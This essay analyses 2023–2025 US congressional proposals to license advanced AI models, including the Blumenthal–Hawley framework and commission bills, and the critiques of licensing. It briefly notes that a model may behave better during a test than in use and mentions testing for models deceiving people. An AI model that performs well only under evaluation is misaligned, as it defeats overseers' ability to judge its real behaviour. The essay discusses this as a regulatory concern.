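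In his written testimony, Altman also asked the government to consider "facilitating multi-stakeholder processes" to write and update the safety standards, evaluation requirements and disclosure practices for licensed or registered models, with input from a broad range of experts and organizations. An agency would normally have to go through notice and comment to make those standards binding. But the participants would already have made most of the choices in the multi-stakeholder process, where the convener decides whom to invite and does not have to respond to anyone else. If the government formally set up an advisory committee, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would generally require open meetings and a balanced membership, but it would not guarantee a seat to a person who asked for one.

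The one firm benefit to the public in his testimony was a proposal that companies publish the results of their safety evaluations. Critics could have examined those results, which would have been useful only if the companies had run the right tests.

Hawley came closest among the senators to giving ordinary people legal power, because he distrusted the agency. He told the May witnesses that regulators "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why anyone harmed by AI should not be able to sue the company, including in class actions. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade and would leave gaps, particularly for misinformation spread in bulk, where no single piece does provable damage. He did not want to rule out lawsuits, though, and Montgomery said that IBM had long favoured holding companies to a standard of reasonable care. Marcus had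 also named capture as a danger of licensing, because the burden might keep out small companies while nothing else changed. By July Blumenthal had come to support combining a licensing agency with private lawsuits. He called the lawsuits "one very good check on the captivity of Federal entities", and noted for the record that the witnesses were nodding.

Hawley's right of action is a plausible check on companies, because the threat of damages does not depend on an official's willingness to act. It is an indirect check on a captured agency. A successful suit makes the company pay but leaves the license in force, and the judge has no occasion to ask whether the agency should have granted it. The plaintiff must also have been harmed, so the microbiologist who expects the next model to be dangerous could not have used the right of action until the model had hurt somebody.

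## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the commission bills of 2023

After the summer hearings, Blumenthal wanted an agency and Hawley wanted lawsuits. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, published in September 2023, included both. It is about a page long, with five headings covering licensing, liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Nearly every sentence is about what Congress or companies "should" do, and the framework contains no definitions, deadlines or penalties.

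Two other pairs of senators had already introduced complete bills that year to create commissions over digital platforms. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to license the largest platforms, while Michael Bennet and Peter Welch wanted a regulator that would not issue licenses. Neither bill was mainly about frontier models, but both had to settle questions the framework left open, such as who may become a party to a proceeding.

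### The licensing paragraph

Under the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published, companies "should be required to register with an independent oversight body" if they develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for risky purposes, such as facial recognition. Licensing comes up only in the next sentence. To get a license, companies would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting.

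The framework does not make clear whether a company could lawfully release a model without a license. Its heading refers to a "licensing regime", and the oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", so the senators evidently expected companies to apply. But no sentence forbids unlicensed development or release, and none lets the body refuse or revoke a license. Readers at the time mostly assumed that it would have those powers. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's note to its clients, describes registration and licensing as successive steps. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a response from an advocacy group, companies would have to "apply for and receive a license". These readers probably understood the senators correctly. Still, Congress could have enacted only the sentence about registration,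 in which case officials would have had no license applications to refuse.

The conditions are also weaker than they look, because a developer would have to maintain a testing program but its models would not have to pass a test. Amodei, by contrast, had proposed in July that models should pass a battery of tests before release. Under the framework, a company whose thorough testing program found a serious danger might still meet the condition, unless the oversight body decided that good risk management required withholding the model. The license also seems to apply to the company rather than to a particular model. If so, a licensed company could release its next model without a new decision that critics could contest.

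The senators defined "sophisticated" only by the example of GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market. An agency could take that as a fixed level of ability, in which case the number of licensees would grow every year as more developers reached it. It could also take it to mean the best models of the day, and license a handful of companies. The high-risk category instead depends on what people do with a model. This resembles IBM's approach from the May hearing, but applies it to the developer, who may not know what every customer is doing.

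The senators did not specify in the licensing paragraph whether an existing agency could become the oversight body. The transparency paragraph refers to "the new oversight body", which suggests they had a new one in mind, but they did not choose between a commission and an office in a department, or state who would appoint and dismiss its leaders. "Independent" could mean independent of the president or of the industry. The only safeguard they described concerns the industry. Personnel would be subject to "strong conflict of interest rules" to limit capture and the revolving door between the regulator and the companies. Hawley had raised this concern in May, but the senators did not say whether officials would have to sell their shares or wait before taking a job with a licensee.

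Under the framework, Congress would also consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the federal body. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal said they had "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers. With this shared enforcement, outsiders could complain to a state attorney general if the federal body did nothing. Most attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to listen. But they could act only on breaches of the law, so they could not help someone who thought the federal body had followed its rules and still licensed a dangerous model.

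### What a critic could use

The framework does not provide for hearings on applications, a right to intervene, or public comment on applications or rules. It would give people outside the companies and the government some other ways to get information or seek redress, which become available at different times.

The oversight body would run a public database where consumers and researchers could easily look up AI models and systems, along with reports of significant incidents and harmful failures. The database's value to a critic would depend on when entries appear. If the body published each registration as it arrived, the microbiologist from the earlier example would learn of a new model while officials were still considering it, and could send them her test results. If it published only after granting a license, she could still use the entry to prepare for the company's next model. The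 incident reports would also be good evidence for tightening the rules.

Developers would also have to give independent researchers "access to data necessary to evaluate A.I. model performance". This is the most useful provision for outside researchers, because none of the licensing plans senators had heard in the hearings gave them a right to a company's data. But the wording covers data and may not include access to the model itself, and a company could argue that "performance" means accuracy rather than danger. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an independent researcher. The duty is not tied to the license, so the data could arrive long after the licensing decision.

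The framework supports private rights of action, which would let people sue companies whose AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms". It would also make clear that AI does not fall under Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The framework has no corresponding way for people to challenge the oversight body.

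The right to human review protects individuals. Companies that use AI in consequential situations would have to tell people when it is making decisions, particularly adverse ones. The senators wrote that companies should "have the right to a human review", but they obviously meant the people affected. Someone denied a loan by an AI system, for example, could ask for a person to review the decision. This right might matter more to most people than anything in the licensing paragraph, but it concerns one decision by one company and applies only after the model is in use.

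### If Congress had enacted the text as written

A statute in these words would have left the licensing body to define nearly everything, and section 553 of the APA would normally have required it to take public comment on its rules. The vagueness would therefore have helped the public in one respect, because anyone could have commented on the proposed definition of "sophisticated", whereas outsiders can only lobby their representatives about a compute threshold that Congress sets. This opportunity would not have been guaranteed, however, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that agencies may also develop policy through decisions in individual cases.

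The agency would have decided license applications by informal adjudication, since the framework does not contain the word "hearing". A critic would have had only the APA's defaults, which would have let her ask to appear under section 555(b) and sue if she could show an injury. The company applying would have had much stronger protection under section 558.

If the law required only registration, a critic would have even fewer ways to challenge a model. An official who cannot refuse a filing makes no decision about the model, so there is no proceeding to take part in and probably nothing to appeal. The framework confuses "register" and "license," but a critic's procedural rights would depend on which one the law required.

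### The hearing of September 12

Blumenthal's subcommittee discussed the framework at a hearing on September 12, 2023. He told the witnesses that he and Hawley had "circulated this framework to encourage comment" and would welcome criticism from anyone, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. Senators were due to meet technology executives privately the next day, in a forum organized by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and Hawley made a point of thanking Brad Smith of Microsoft for answering questions in public.

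Smith, who endorsed the framework, compared its license to a driver's license, saying, "You can't drive a car until you get a license." He also said that one agency could not handle everything and that the FDA, for example, should keep approving drugs and would need its own ability to assess AI.

Hawley was not persuaded that a future license made companies trustworthy now. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he understood to be 13. Smith replied that he was not asking for trust and said, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith did not agree to raise the age but offered to discuss further what it should be.

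Jon Ossoff asked whether the law would cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment, or every model above some level of ability. Smith said that people in industry, government and universities were still working on this. He said a model like GPT-4 is fairly easy to regulate because it is expensive and few companies can build one. But he imagined an academic making an open-source model that does only four things well, and supposed that someone could use it to create a new virus. A compute threshold would probably miss such a model. Smith did not want a license that only a few big companies could get, or one required without good reason, and he praised the framework for starting to define the question.

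Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model itself would need one. Smith said it was more the model, and compared it to a Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies before an airline can fly it. His answer is much clearer than the framework's text, but it was one executive's preference. The 737 MAX, which Blumenthal mentioned as an example of the world's respect for American aviation approval, also shows a weakness in the comparison. The FAA had certified that aircraft before two of them crashed and killed 346 people. Outsiders have little part in certification, which is mostly between the manufacturer and the agency.

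William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, preferred to regulate AI by use, with more oversight for a model that determines a medical procedure than for one that controls a building's temperature. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality" and warned that developers would train models abroad if American rules were too strict. He said the parameters of a very large model would fit on a USB drive. Nvidia had an interest in this argument because it sells the chips that a compute threshold would count, but he was right that models are easy to copy. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of his testimony, Dally also acknowledged that frontier models may have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect. That is a problem for his approach, because an agency that looks only at a model's intended use would miss them.

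Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, raised the most serious objection. He told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary "half measures" that let companies reduce the law to box-checking while continuing the business practices behind the harm. He wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data they hold, and outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all.

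Smith and Blumenthal endorsed Hartzog's attack on half measures. Mazie Hirono said she wasn't sure what it meant. Hartzog praised the senators for bringing many tools to the problem, but his description of half measures closely fits the license conditions, which are programs a company must maintain. His criticism also applies to public participation. Someone who thinks facial recognition in public places is wrong would gain little from a right to intervene in a licensing case, which would decide whether the developer has a satisfactory risk-management program.

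Senator John Kennedy doubted that the Senate could yet write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose" and favored small steps, such as a requirement to tell consumers when they are dealing with a robot and who owns it. The year ended without a licensing bill based on the framework. Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce their bill on testing advanced models until 2025.

### Responses from outside Congress

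CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, was cautiously favorable. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to check how AI is being used and to license AI software. CSET mainly argued that the government must define safety, responsibility and harm before it can require companies to achieve or avoid them. It offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures, as a starting point. Such a collection would also make a good foundation for the framework's public database, and people outside the companies already report to it.

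The Center for AI Policy was more enthusiastic and asked Congress to pass the framework into law. It wanted the statute to set specific criteria for which systems need a license, drawn up in consultation with "diverse stakeholders", and the oversight body to adjust those criteria as training became more efficient. Officials would consider a developer's technical safeguards, its security against theft, and its tests for dangerous abilities such as designing bioweapons or deceiving people. This review would come much closer to judging an actual model than the senators' four programs do.

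The group also proposed a quick exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for autonomous transportation, demand forecasting and fraud detection. Without such an exemption, the agency could spend most of its time on harmless applications. But the exemption would determine which models get a real review, and the group did not propose letting anyone outside the agency question those decisions. Its examples also conflict with the framework's concern for consumers, because a fraud detector that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still cause a bank to wrongly freeze somebody's account.

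The Center for AI Policy went further than the senators on lawsuits. It recommended strict liability when an AI model causes more than $100 million in tangible damage, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. It reasoned that standards of care go out of date too quickly in this field. It also wanted victims to be able to recover from the developer when the person who misused the model has no money. Neither group asked for hearings on applications or a right to intervene.

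### Warren and Graham: a license for being large

Senators Warren and Graham introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* on July 27. The bill would set competition and privacy rules and create a five-member commission to regulate online platforms. The president could dismiss commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission's Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms would license the biggest companies. Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* called the bill the first outline of the kind of agency Altman and Marcus had asked for.

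The license is unusual because the Office has no general power to refuse it. Under section 2602, the Office "shall grant a license to each operator" of a platform that the commission has designated as dominant. The exception is a foreign applicant that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States finds to be a threat to national security. Outsiders would therefore have nothing to contest when a license is granted, and the important decision is whether to revoke it.

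Only the licensing office can start a revocation, by petitioning the commission. The commission must consider whether the company has engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it has failed to address the causes. The company has up to 180 days to respond, the commission has up to another 180 to rule, and the license ends a year after the ruling, or later if the company goes to court. A company that lost its license could not operate in the United States, a penalty severe enough that officials might never use it. Even an uncontested case could last about two years, which is too slow for an agency responding to a dangerous model.

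Under section 2115, the commission "may admit as a party" to a hearing an interested state or municipality, a representative of interested consumers or security holders, a competitor of one of the parties, or anyone else whose participation it thinks may be in the public interest. These categories are broad enough to include the microbiologist, but the word "may" lets the commission decide whether to admit her. The wording closely follows section 308 of the Federal Power Act, the 1935 law on interstate electricity, which explains the mention of security holders. Under the rules of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which applies that law, a person who files a timely motion automatically becomes a party if nobody objects within 15 days. A commission with this kind of discretion can therefore make admission easy, although one less open to public participation could rewrite the rule.

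Admission as a party would matter because the bill lets any "person aggrieved" by a final order request a rehearing, but lets only parties appeal the order to the D.C. Circuit. Someone the commission refused to admit would normally be unable to challenge the order in court. Texas and the Texas landowner faced the same obstacle in the nuclear waste case of 2025. The bill also gives a company 90 days to challenge the revocation of its license, but has no equivalent provision for people who object when the commission decides not to revoke a license.

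Warren and Graham's bill gives the public more opportunity to comment and complain than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework does. The commission would make its rules under section 553 and set up advisory boards, including one on AI, to recommend rules. Each board would have 15 members: five from platforms, five technical experts, and five academics, experts or public-interest advocates without commercial ties. Anyone could complain about a violation by telephone or on a website, and the Office would publish the complaints with personal details removed. The official who manages the complaints would also head the office that can seek revocation, which is sensible, though the bill would not require him to act on them.

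State attorneys general could sue, which the framework had only asked Congress to consider. So could any person whose interest "has been or is threatened or adversely affected" by a violation, and a court could award an injunction, damages and attorney fees. Because the clause includes threatened interests, a plaintiff could sometimes sue before the harm was done. But the titles plaintiffs could sue under deal with content moderation, privacy, national security and competition, and the table of contents has no section on testing AI models before release.

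Whether the bill covered a frontier developer would have depended on the company's size. The bill's definition of a platform includes digital assistants and services that answer queries from large amounts of information, so a chatbot might well qualify. A public company's platform would need at least 50 million monthly users in the United States or 100,000 business users, and its owner would need domestic sales or a market value above $550 billion. A private company's platform would need 25 million users or 75,000 business users, and its owner would need assets or earnings above $30 billion. In either case, a billion users worldwide could substitute for the financial threshold. The senators had companies like Google and Microsoft in mind. OpenAI was private in 2023, and nothing public then suggested that it met either the financial threshold or the worldwide user threshold. The bill would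 not have covered a small laboratory, however dangerous its model.

Even for a dominant platform, the only provision aimed directly at AI products is that the commission's rules "may require" operators to file a notice about AI processes they make available to the public. This is a registration requirement that the commission could choose not to impose. LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no action on the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

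### Bennet: a commission without licenses

Bennet and Welch introduced their bill on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman's testimony. The table of contents in AGORA's archived copy, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), lists no section on licenses or license revocation. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* overstated the bill's focus on AI when it described the bill as specifically targeting AI. The findings and definitions mention generative AI, but the commission would oversee online platforms.

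The definition of a platform includes services that offer users "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes". ChatGPT would almost certainly have qualified, without having to meet Warren and Graham's thresholds, unless the government had classed OpenAI as a small business. The commission would have had authority over the underlying model only as part of the online service. A company could have trained a model, used it internally or perhaps released its weights for download without running a platform.

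The commission would decide whether to require platforms it designated as systemically important to undergo audits of their algorithms, publish regular risk assessments about harmful content, and make disclosures that would let trusted outside researchers study them. Outsiders could have learned something about a chatbot from the risk assessments, though these would probably not cover its help with pathogens.

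In their findings, the sponsors complained that platforms write their own rules "without meaningful democratic input or accountability". They proposed involving the public in writing the rules. A Code Council would propose behavioral codes and technical standards, and the commission would put them through "public review" before examining them and voting. The commission would have to follow the same steps for its own code on designing services for children. The bill also has sections on petitions, private enforcement and court challenges to the commission's orders. A rule for systemically important platforms could have set safety standards for chatbots, and critics could have argued for strict ones. But companies would not have needed permission for individual releases, so critics could not have contested them.

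The bill would also let the commission train unpaid volunteers with relevant expertise, such as software engineers and data scientists, to monitor violations. Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission similar authority to use volunteers in policing amateur radio. The microbiologist might have qualified, and she would have been checking on companies from inside the process. But she would have been poorly placed to criticize the commission itself, because it could dismiss volunteers and write their rules of conduct.

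## The objections to licensing, and whether public participation answers them

Civil-liberties lawyers, free-market campaigners, open-source developers and computer scientists were among those who criticized licensing within weeks of Altman's testimony. Few of them discussed hearings or public comment. But the objection that industry would capture the agency depends on who takes part in its decisions, so a bill that gave outsiders a role could partly answer it. Public participation would not answer some other objections.

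### A moat for the first companies

Free-market groups saw Altman's request for licensing as a business strategy. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* accused him of wanting a "regulatory moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) argued that large companies can afford to deal with the bureaucracy and can influence the requirements until the cost keeps newer firms away.

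The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group with different politics, had a similar worry. In EFF's *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical*, first published in July 2023, Corynne McSherry told lawmakers to consult experts and civil society, "not just CEOs". She thought big companies could easily bear the burden of a government license, while small competitors and volunteer open-source projects often could not. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, wrote that the companies' lobbying for licenses could itself be seen as capture. They expected that if the lobbying succeeded, the companies would dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

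Other industries provide some evidence for this. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. It also cites a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, from a sample of 63 products. That figure overstates the cost of the license because it covers research and trials, much of which a careful company would pay for anyway. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues from the history of radio spectrum licenses that licensing is anti-competitive.

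Supporters replied that the license would cover only a few companies. Microsoft said it wanted regulation to cover only the small number of models that redefine the frontier. Hawley told Axios (*Battle brewing over AI licensing*, 2023) that a regime only major corporations could comply with "would defeat the purpose", and that he had something closer to disclosure in mind. Blumenthal said there was a way to make compliance manageable for firms with fewer resources, but did not describe it.

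This reply works for a startup that never trains a frontier model. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably also pay for the tests. But the reply doesn't address the second half of Reason's argument, because the largest companies would still have the most influence over the tests and any later change to the threshold.

Americans for Prosperity also feared capture by politicians. The group argued that licensing lets the government push companies towards conduct it prefers, and asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a license for its chatbot. Developers have some legal protection. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection without ruling out regulation, and due process requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.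 An independent commission would have been another safeguard in 2023, but presidents now have more control over commissions. Publishing the reasons for each refusal would help, since it would make a political motive harder to hide.

### Weights that anyone can copy

An open model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run, copy or alter it. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, told Axios that his company could be transparent about a model's performance and limits but could not know how the wider community would use it. He was wary of a line that let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research and shut out everyone else. Some critics thought licensing would harm open models first because nobody controls them after release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Meta's LLaMA model the "canary in the coal mine".

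More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in late 2023, including Narayanan, McSherry and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The statement does not mention licenses. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control could protect against society-wide harm.

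A license could still apply to an open model, but only before the developer publishes the weights. The agency's approval would be final, because nobody can recall the copies. Officials would therefore have to anticipate every later modification, including the removal of safeguards, and might refuse most strong open models. Someone who fears a catastrophe may accept that result, but the license would then be close to the ban that Mozilla's signatories were worried about.

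Openness also doesn't always protect small developers. *Open for Business* (Widder, Whittaker and Myers West, 2023) found that some powerful companies use the language of openness to strengthen their market position while benefiting from unpaid contributors. A blanket exemption for open models would therefore help some of the companies that critics of licensing distrust. But an open model lets the microbiologist from the earlier example run her own tests without asking anyone's permission. She would lose that ability under a law that led companies to keep their weights private, and a right to testify would do little to make up for that unless it came with access to the model.

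The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked the public about open-weight models in *Dual use foundation artificial intelligence models widely available*, a notice that invited written comments until March 27, 2024. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, sent a joint letter, and Mozilla (2024) accused leading companies of citing misuse to stifle competition and limit oversight. That July, NTIA recommended monitoring the risks of open models but not restricting them for the time being. It is impossible to tell how much the comments mattered, but the people who feared a licensing rule could put their evidence on the record before anyone wrote one.

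### Whether anyone could enforce it

Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection was that a malicious developer can train a model without a license. Governments could make data centers report customers who use a great deal of computing power, but they argued that as training gets cheaper, this would require ever more intrusive surveillance. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, could have been trained for less than $1 million, using 384 graphics processors for 60 days. (At the hourly prices they quote, the bill would be between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range.) They concluded that a license would "at most, buy a few years of time".

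Critics were right that any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reach every year. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the compute cost of training a frontier model is rising rapidly, and that these large training runs may be visible to the companies that supply the computing power. A license for the strongest models of the day is therefore easier to enforce than a license for every model above a fixed danger threshold. A delay of a few years could also be valuable if governments used it to improve defences against the misuse they expected, though nothing in a licensing law would make them do so.

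Kapoor and Narayanan also said that licensing would concentrate the industry, with thousands of applications sharing the same vulnerabilities and a few companies setting the limits of acceptable speech. This is hard to reconcile with their first objection, because a license that developers can easily ignore won't leave the market to a handful of firms. Licensing could be widely evaded and still concentrate the industry if honest small developers gave up while criminals and foreign laboratories carried on. That would be a bad outcome, but it wouldn't happen under a law that most serious developers obeyed.

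Guha and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and found problems with all four. Disclosure may require information that nobody can collect, and registration criteria may not track risk. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive and the auditors must stay independent of the companies they audit. Licensing has most of the problems of registration, and officials must also decide in advance what makes a model good enough, which is difficult because a general-purpose model, unlike a car, has no single use to test. Companies also update their models often, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new license.

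The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has begun to let an initial approval cover some later updates. Guha and colleagues consider this experience useful but doubt that it transfers to frontier models. They also warn that regulation could target the wrong thing. In an appendix, they show that browsing Wikipedia turns up information about pandemic pathogens much like what chatbots gave in a widely reported 2023 study, and they suggest that controlling laboratories and suppliers might do more good. Because their comparison covers only the chatbots of that time, an agency would have to repeat it for each new generation, and pre-release testing would be one way to do that.

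Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the article, recommends reporting of adverse events and third-party audits under government oversight. These steps are more modest than licensing and would let officials learn about risks without a large new staff. They would be useful to outsiders if the reports were public, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a release.

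### Drug approval as a model

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has spent much of his career studying the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that when companies need approval before release, they test more thoroughly because the agency can refuse approval, and the agency can shape the tests because it needs the results for its decision. Registration alone would therefore probably produce less evidence for both officials and outsiders.

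Critics of licensing doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make pre-market approval work for drugs. A molecule stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new software in ways that change its risks. Toxicologists know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability from trials on many patients. For AI, nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. Testers tend to check the scenarios they have already imagined, as regulators did before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

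Inspection is another weakness, even in drug regulation. The FDA required companies to carry out 85 studies on drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI developers with American banks, which file hundreds of indicators every quarter and are monitored by more than 60,000 government examiners.

But they warn against reading their argument as an "impossibility result". In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to remove bad drugs from the market, but it did not require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. Regulators could similarly learn enough from lighter AI rules to run an approval system later. The argument's proponents acknowledge that a catastrophe might come first, and that some harms leave no chance to learn from them.

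Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. The market concentration that EFF and Reason feared may therefore be one of the conditions for a workable license. A bill cannot fully satisfy both concerns. Licensing only five companies is practical but invites regulatory capture, and although extending the requirement to five hundred may be fairer, officials will then miss most of what the companies do.

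Outsiders could help most by identifying harms that testers fail to imagine. A biologist, a bank's security officer and a suicide counsellor will each think of different failures, and a comment period or public hearing is an easy way to collect their ideas. Outsiders would not help track altered copies of a model.

### What outsiders add, and what they cost

Hardly anyone in the 2023 debate made a detailed argument for hearings on AI licenses. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, two research groups that later studied drug regulation for its lessons, chose a model in which the agency listens to outsiders without making them parties. The fuller case for participation comes from general work on regulation. In the early 1990s the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator and a company that deal only with each other can slide from cooperation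 into collusion. They proposed admitting a public interest group as a third party that could see the regulator's information, join the negotiations and sue. Supporters of participation also argue that outsiders bring evidence officials lack, and that people accept a decision more readily when they could contest it.

Opponents argue that hearings cause delay, expose secrets, favour whoever can pay for lawyers, and help China. The history of nuclear licensing allows a rough test of both sides' arguments, because one company went through two contested cases for similar plants and got opposite results.

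In January 1991 Louisiana Energy Services applied to build a uranium enrichment plant near Homer, Louisiana, between two small Black communities. A residents' group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, intervened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff finished their safety and environmental reviews in 1994 and supported the license. The residents' expert, the sociologist Robert Bullard, showed that the population within a mile of the 78 sites first considered averaged about 28 percent Black, compared with about 97 percent within a mile of the chosen site. In May 1997 the licensing board refused the license and ordered the staff to investigate whether discrimination had affected the choice. The Commission overturned that order in April 1998 but told the staff to look again at the plant's effects on the two communities. The company withdrew the same month, more than seven years after applying.

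It applied again in December 2003, this time in Lea County, New Mexico. Two state agencies, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, and an anti-nuclear organization intervened. The state settled in return for limits on the storage of depleted uranium. The advocacy groups continued their challenge and lost, first before the agency and then in a federal appeals court. The Commission issued the license in June 2006, 30 months after the application.

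The Louisiana case supports the advocates on evidence, because the agency's staff had the list of sites but had not drawn the conclusion that residents did. Outsiders do not always add so much. In 2012 a board agreed with Public Citizen and others that the applicant for a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was under foreign control, but the agency's staff had already reached the same view by then.

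The evidence on capture is more mixed. A residents' group beat an applicant that the staff supported, but the Commission then reversed the most damaging finding. Comments can also protect participation itself, as when the Commission dropped from its 2026 hearing rule two proposals that would have made things harder for small groups. Legitimacy is the hardest claim to check. The hearing reconciled New Mexico's officials, who ended their opposition once they had won conditions, but not the advocacy groups, which went to court.

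The right to intervene was the same in both cases, but their lengths were very different. The Commission had set a schedule for the second, while in the first the main hearings had to wait more than three years for the staff. Licensing can also be slow without opponents. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, longer than the whole New Mexico case, although outsiders have no right to become parties to FDA reviews. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, and researchers suspected that the agency had saved some of that time by relying on weaker evidence.

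Even 30 months would far outlast most frontier models, so delay is a strong objection to a full hearing on every release. It is a much weaker objection to hearings on a developer's overall license, or to public comment on tests and thresholds, which an agency can collect once for many models. An agency could also hold the hearing after a release, but only if it could still order the company to withdraw the model's weights.

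The design of enrichment centrifuges is classified, yet both cases went ahead because the parties mostly argued about sites, money and waste. An AI hearing could likewise cover a company's security, its monitoring and whether it ran the required tests. But the microbiologist's objection concerns the test of whether a model gives help with pathogens, and the details of that test may be dangerous to publish. She would need a closed session and probably a security clearance, and people who could not attend would have to trust the result.

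The worry about well-funded parties is justified, but closing the process to the public would not fix it, because companies would still meet officials privately. In a 2011 study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found that industry supplied about 81 percent of the comments on an average rule, and public interest groups about 4 percent. The Louisiana residents won their ruling with lawyers from the Sierra Club's legal defense fund, and Congress has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since the 1980s from paying intervenors' expenses. An AI bill would have to fund some public participation to make it balanced.

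Guha and colleagues warn that onerous licenses could work as a partial ban while competing countries develop AI freely. The history of uranium enrichment gives this some support. The United States did not open another commercial enrichment plant until 2010, in New Mexico, and for years its reactors depended heavily on Russian uranium. The hearing was not the only cause, because the company could have answered the remaining questions in 1998 and chose to leave. But a country can fall behind during a careful licensing process, and AI developers move faster than enrichment companies.

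### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The free-market groups continued to object. In October 2024, Americans for Prosperity's foundation used the notice-and-comment process to oppose a proposed Commerce Department rule that would have made developers report on advanced models, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation*. The rule would not have required a license. The government had not finished it when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A year after the foundation's comment, Americans for Prosperity (2025) told the White House science office that outdated or misaligned rules could delay AI tools.

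These groups began to ask for federal action, though they still opposed licensing. In testimony at a hearing on “AI at a Crossroads,” Thierer (2025) urged a House subcommittee to act promptly. A coalition letter published by CCAGW (2026), a campaign against government waste, supported a federal law that would temporarily displace state AI rules. Americans for Prosperity was among the signatories.

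By then, some harms had already occurred. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming intimate attachments to chatbots, one of them OpenAI's ChatGPT. It considers whether AI companies owe users a duty of care, and criticises a bill of Hawley's that would impose one. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, argues instead that the harms of unregulated AI call for enforceable protections. Those protections need not include hearings, although the group had spent years as an intervenor in nuclear cases.

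In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued again that governments should make society more resilient to misuse rather than try to stop capable models from spreading. Mozilla told the White House that openness, competition and accountability should come first, and complained that too much AI development happened out of public view. EFF kept its 2023 post online, and by July 2026 had changed only a few words in its opening points.

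Altman made the clearest reversal in 2025, when he opposed requiring approval before release. This put him on the same side as the critics who had accused him of wanting a license to keep out competitors, though for different reasons. Hawley moved towards stricter control. In 2023 he had described the license to Axios as something like disclosure, but in September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill on testing advanced models.

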